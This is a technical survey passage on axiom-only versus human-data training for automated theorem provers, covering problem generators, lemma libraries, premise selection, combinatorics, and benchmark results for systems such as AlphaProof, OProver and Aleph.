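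The generator then has to produce harder or more varied theorems. Firoiu and colleagues suggest training the proposer, rewarding it for short but difficult theorems. They would keep the theorems varied by adding noise, or by training the proposer alongside the prover so that the standard of difficulty keeps changing. Minimo later trained the two together and had problems with padding.

Lin and colleagues get new problems from failed proofs. A failed attempt often contains unproved subgoals, which are usually easier than the original problem. A Lean command extracts each one as a separate statement. Since a subgoal may be false, they also add its negation to the training set. People wrote their original problems, but the same method would work on conjectures like Minimo's.

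AlphaProof can generate training problems after it has seen the test problem. It creates simpler, more general and otherwise related versions of that problem, trains on them and then tries the original again. Hubert and colleagues report that this raised the score from 39.4% to 56.1% on a held-out part of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition. The method used an average of 500 days of processor time per problem. It deals directly with the mismatch between generated and human problems, because the training problems are based on the test problem itself.

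### Theorems the generator cannot produce

The forward proposer's output always has the form "the axioms imply a single clause." Firoiu and colleagues call a human theorem forward-proposable if it can take this form. By their count, 471 of the 606 TPTP theorems (77.7%) qualify.

The test uses the negated theorem because many TPTP problems already come in that form. In the family example, one clause states that any child of bob is a grandchild of alice. Its negation is that some particular person, c, is a child of bob and is not a grandchild of alice. This gives two separate facts, each with one literal and no variables. A theorem is forward-proposable if its negation consists only of such facts and, apart from names such as c, uses only symbols from the axioms.

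Three kinds of theorem fail the test:

- **Theorems with general hypotheses.** "If everyone has a parent, then everyone has a grandparent" adds an assumption about all people to the axioms. A hypothesis about particular people, such as "if dave is a parent of alice", causes no difficulty because it can become one literal of the clause.
- **Theorems with new symbols.** The family axioms do not mention siblings, so a theorem about siblings has to bring its own definition.
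- **Existential claims.** The proposer can derive that alice is a grandparent of charlie, but not the weaker statement that charlie has a grandparent.

The next table sets these counts beside the results that Aygün and colleagues obtained in 2020 on the same theorems:

| Field | Human theorems | Forward-proposable | Solved by basic prover | Solved with small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory | 183 | 177 | 15 | 43 |
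| Geometry | 331 | 230 | 222 | 252 |
| Group theory | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Knowledge representation | 41 | 40 | 4 | 11 |
| Number theory | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set theory | 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 606 | 471 | 255 | 326 |

Number theory stands out because only 4 of its 30 theorems are forward-proposable and training added no solutions. E with its heuristics solved 14 of the 30, so it must have solved at least 10 that are not forward-proposable.

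But the form of the theorems does not explain most of the failures. In field theory, 97% of the theorems are forward-proposable, yet the small network left 140 of 183 unsolved. In geometry, the prover solved at least 22 theorems of a kind its network had never trained on. A low count of forward-proposable theorems is therefore a warning about a field, but a high count does not guarantee that the prover will do well.

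Extending the generator could address each gap. It could add random hypotheses, as AlphaGeometry's generator does, if it checks them for contradictions. It could invent a predicate, include its definition among the premises and derive consequences from it. For existential claims, it could derive a fact about a named object and then hide the name, so that "alice is a grandparent of charlie" becomes "charlie has a grandparent". The prover would then have to find the grandparent. The same method can produce factoring puzzles, which are hard but not instructive, so the generator would also need to filter out such problems.

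### Proofs that are too long without lemmas

Suppose that p(0) is true and that p(x) → p(x + 1) holds for every x. The goal is p(1024). The direct proof applies the rule 1,024 times, going from p(0) to p(1), then to p(2), and so on. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, use this kind of example to show how much lemmas can save. Their shorter proof first establishes rules that take bigger steps:

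| Statement | How to prove it | Uses of a rule or lemma |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) → p(x + 2) | Apply the original rule twice | 2 |
| p(x) → p(x + 4) | Apply the previous lemma twice | 2 |
| p(x) → p(x + 8) | Apply the previous lemma twice | 2 |
| Seven more lemmas, up to p(x) → p(x + 1024) | Apply the previous lemma twice each time | 14 |
| p(1024) | Apply the last lemma to p(0) | 1 |

The total is 21 uses instead of 1,024. Hetzl and colleagues prove that every proof without lemmas needs all 1,024 uses of the rule. For p(2048), the direct proof needs another 1,024 uses and the proof with lemmas needs two more. For some other theorems in first-order logic, the gap between proofs with and without lemmas grows even faster than exponentially.

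As in Wernhard's measure, a lemma saves steps only if it is used more than once. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) makes the same point about Lean, where removing a lemma means copying its proof to every place that used it. In the example above, each lemma contains two copies of the one before, so ten doublings produce 1,024 copies of the first.

This affects some provers more than others. The resolution provers of Firoiu and Aygün's teams can create such lemmas during a proof, because resolving the rule with itself gives p(x) → p(x + 2), but they don't keep the lemma for the next problem. Minimo is affected more because it can use only the axioms and definitions, and Poesia and colleagues warn that proofs of this kind soon grow too long for search to find. After five rounds of training, the longest proof Minimo had found for one of its own conjectures was 11 steps in propositional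 logic and 7 in arithmetic.

In proofs by induction, a lemma may be indispensable. *E-Generalization Using Grammars* (2014) gives an example from arithmetic in which the proof gets stuck at the expression x·(y·z) + x·y. This expression comes up in proving that (x·y)·z = x·(y·z) by induction on z:

1. Assume that the equation holds for z. The task is to prove it for z + 1.
2. The left side, (x·y)·(z + 1), equals (x·y)·z + x·y. By the assumption, this is x·(y·z) + x·y.
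3. The right side, x·(y·(z + 1)), equals x·(y·z + y).
4. The two sides match if x·(y·z) + x·y = x·(y·z + y).

The last equation is a case of the distributive law, which needs its own induction. A prover that can only rewrite the current goal cannot proceed from here.

To check for this problem, a builder can take a human proof of a theorem the prover failed to prove, add the proof's lemmas to the axioms, and run the prover again. If the prover now succeeds, it was missing the lemmas. The result no longer counts as axiom-only, but it shows what to fix.

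The fix is to keep useful theorems, as Ota and colleagues' agent does. Hetzl and colleagues find them another way, starting from a finished proof without lemmas. Their program lists the values the proof substituted into each rule and looks for a compact description of the list. For instance, a direct proof of p(8) uses the rule at 0 through 7. Each of these numbers can be written as a + b + c, where a is 0 or 4, b is 0 or 2, and c is 0 or 1. This pattern corresponds to the doubling lemmas, and the program constructs lemmas to match it. The method needs no human mathematics, but it does need a complete proof to start from, so it would have to find lemmas in proofs of small cases such as p(8) before a search could reach p(1024). The lemma p(x) → p(x + 4) alone would reduce the proof of p(1024) to 256 steps.

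*DreamProver* (2026) builds its lemma library by alternating between two stages. First, a prover breaks theorems into smaller problems and solves them using the current lemmas. Then the system groups similar lemmas, discards some and replaces each group with a more general version. The system practises on a set of theorems supplied at the start, so an axiom-only version would have to use generated theorems instead.

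### Too many premises to choose from

A growing library makes search harder, because every stored theorem is one more thing to try. If a rule combines two facts, a prover with 10 facts has 100 ordered pairs to consider, and one with 1,000 facts has a million. This effect appeared in Wernhard's tests, where 100 lemmas helped the prover Vampire far more than 12,000 did.

Minimo would reach this limit early. Its proving environment lists every available step before the network chooses one, and Poesia and colleagues expect this listing to become too slow with a large library. They consider premise selection, which narrows the library to a few relevant facts, as important as growing it. Earlier selection methods relied on hand-written heuristics or learned from human proofs, but a prover that starts from axioms needs a method that improves along with its other parts.

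Generated proofs could supply the training data, because each one records which theorems it used. A network could learn to rank those theorems above the rest of the library. The labels would have the same flaw as Aygün and colleagues' negative examples, since an unused theorem might have led to another proof.

The Lean prover in *OProver* looks up proofs of similar statements before it writes its own. To measure the benefit, *OProver* removed the retrieved proofs from a version of the prover that could not revise a proof after an error message. This lowered the larger model's scores on five tests by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points. The smaller model lost up to 3.4 points, though its score on one test did not change.

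These losses are small, but they probably understate how much premise selection would matter to a prover trained from scratch. OProver had already been trained on billions of tokens of Lean code, so it can use many library theorems without looking them up. A network trained only on generated proofs can't do this. The most direct check is to give the prover exactly the premises that a known proof uses. If it succeeds with those but fails with the full library, the choice of premises caused the failure.

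### Fields without a symbolic engine

Combinatorics has no equivalent of AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. Combinatorics problems involve colourings, games, arrangements and many other objects, and no short list of rules covers them all.

Combinatorics is also hard for provers that do not need an engine. On olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra but only 20.3% in combinatorics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem but neither combinatorics problem.

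*VERITAS* (2026), a proof-search method for language models, had similar trouble on CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The test used 55 of the problems, including 29 textbook exercises and 22 problems from or proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, the method solved 17, mostly textbook exercises. The same model solved 10 when given five independent attempts per problem.

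So the lack of an engine cannot be the only obstacle. Formal combinatorics problems are also rare, which limits what any prover can learn from them. In the *OProver* corpus, a single category covering combinatorics, logic, probability, topology and computation makes up 6.9% of the statements.

A builder could fall back on a generator that works with any axioms, like the forward proposer or Minimo. This requires no special engine, but it gives up the auxiliary constructions that AlphaGeometry could identify with its engine. A builder could also enumerate small cases by computer and treat the patterns that hold in all of them as conjectures. Gauthier and Urban's program selected its first induction predicates in much the same way.

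### What human mathematics supplies

Human mathematics helps with all five problems at once, and AlphaProof is the clearest example. Hubert and colleagues first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on roughly 300,000 proof steps from mathlib. For reinforcement learning, they used about a million problems written in ordinary language, translated into 80 million formal statements. Mistranslated problems were still useful because the prover could try to prove or disprove the formal statements as written.

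AlphaProof can use lemmas from Mathlib that mathematicians chose and named. The translated problems include all sorts of hypotheses, definitions and existential claims, and nobody has to design a generator for them. The network also learns something from its early training about which theorem to use where.

STP, Dong and Ma's self-play system, needs existing statements as starting points for its conjectures. Onda and colleagues note that these conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting statements are varied. The other provers in the table rely on human mathematics even more directly. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover trained on translations of human problems. Aleph, which its developer Logical Intelligence describes in *Aleph prover* (2026), coordinates calls to general-purpose language models that plan a proof, write its parts and revise the plan.

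| Prover | Human starting material | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP (2025) | Pretrained language model, existing statements | 67.6% | 8 problems |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (August 2025) | Pretrained language model, translated problems | 92.6% | 86 problems |
| AlphaProof (November 2025) | Text and code, mathlib proofs, a million problems | 99.6% | 56.1% of a held-out part |
| OProver (May 2026) | Public Lean collections, mathematics from the web, code | 93.3% | 11.3% |
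| Pythagoras-Prover (June 2026) | Pretrained language model, translated problems | 93.0% | 93 of 672 |
| Aleph (August 2026) | General-purpose language models | Not reported | 672 of 672 |

The scores are not directly comparable, because the provers had very different amounts of computing time. STP's miniF2F score took 25,600 attempts per problem, while OProver's scores took 32. AlphaProof used a corrected version of miniF2F. Familiarity with the problems may also raise some scores, since every model tested in the Pythagoras-Prover paper did worse on altered versions of the miniF2F problems.

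Even so, provers have made clear progress on PutnamBench. In December 2025, the core prover of *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) alone solved 359 of 660 problems on a small compute budget. Eight months later, Aleph finished the whole set at an average cost of about $74 per problem. An earlier version of Aleph, which solved 668 problems, used GPT-5.2, according to Logical Intelligence. Theo, the system in *Beyond the Library* (2026), solved all 32 problems in a random sample. PutnamBench includes combinatorics, so the most capable systems have solved combinatorics problems without a dedicated engine.

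Aleph's proofs contained 18 lemmas and theorems on average, and the longest was 7,598 lines of Lean. Aleph also found that 28 of the formal statements did not match the original English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections. A prover trained only on axioms could not have made these corrections, because it cannot read English.

Firoiu et al., Poesia et al. and Ota et al. report no scores on miniF2F or PutnamBench, and no other axiom-only prover appears to have a published score on either. These benchmarks are a poor fit for such provers because the problems involve real numbers, polynomials, matrices and other objects that mathlib defines and supports with thousands of theorems. A prover that uses those theorems is no longer working from axioms alone, and one that doesn't must first develop the same theory itself, which is the lemma problem on a very large scale.

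AI systems have meanwhile moved on to research problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than 50 years, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Willison (2026) describes ten further results from August, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of OpenAI's next major model found each solution for less than $2,000, though Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. These models, like those that produced the computer-checked research proofs of autumn 2026, were general-purpose models trained on human text.

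### Would more computing power close the gap?

Supporters of axiom-only training can reply that nobody has tried it at AlphaProof's scale. Minimo's experiments took 288 GPU hours. AlphaProof's main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 processor-days, or 1.92 million processor-hours, nearly 7,000 times as many, though on different hardware. Low scores from such small experiments do not show where the method's limits are.

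The best precedent is AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. Poesia and colleagues hope for a similar agent in mathematics, one that starts from axioms and whose progress depends only on the computing power available. The growth theorem in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* gives this hope some mathematical support, if its assumptions hold.

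AlphaProof provides some experimental support. Its scores on held-out problems kept rising as it learned from its own proofs and disproofs. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. This shows that a prover can use a great deal of computing power to become more skilled. But AlphaProof's network had already learned from human proofs, and its practice problems came from people.

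Hubert and colleagues give a reason to doubt the comparison with board games. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so self-play eventually reaches the positions that matter. Mathematics has no single starting position. The axioms are a common starting point in a sense, but Poesia and colleagues observe that the rules of mathematics do not determine which conjecture to work on.

A second reason for doubt is that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible inferences at every step, a thousand times more computing power lets an unguided search look only three steps further ahead. A trained network improves on this by ruling out most of the options, but in Minimo the gains from training were shrinking by the last of the five rounds.

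Poesia and colleagues hope that more computing power will be enough, but only once the agent has a growing library and a learned way to choose premises. Ota and colleagues have added the library, in a system with three axioms and one rule of inference. A fair test of this would combine both additions in a richer system, increase the computing power tenfold several times and measure the agent's score on the same human-written problems after each increase.
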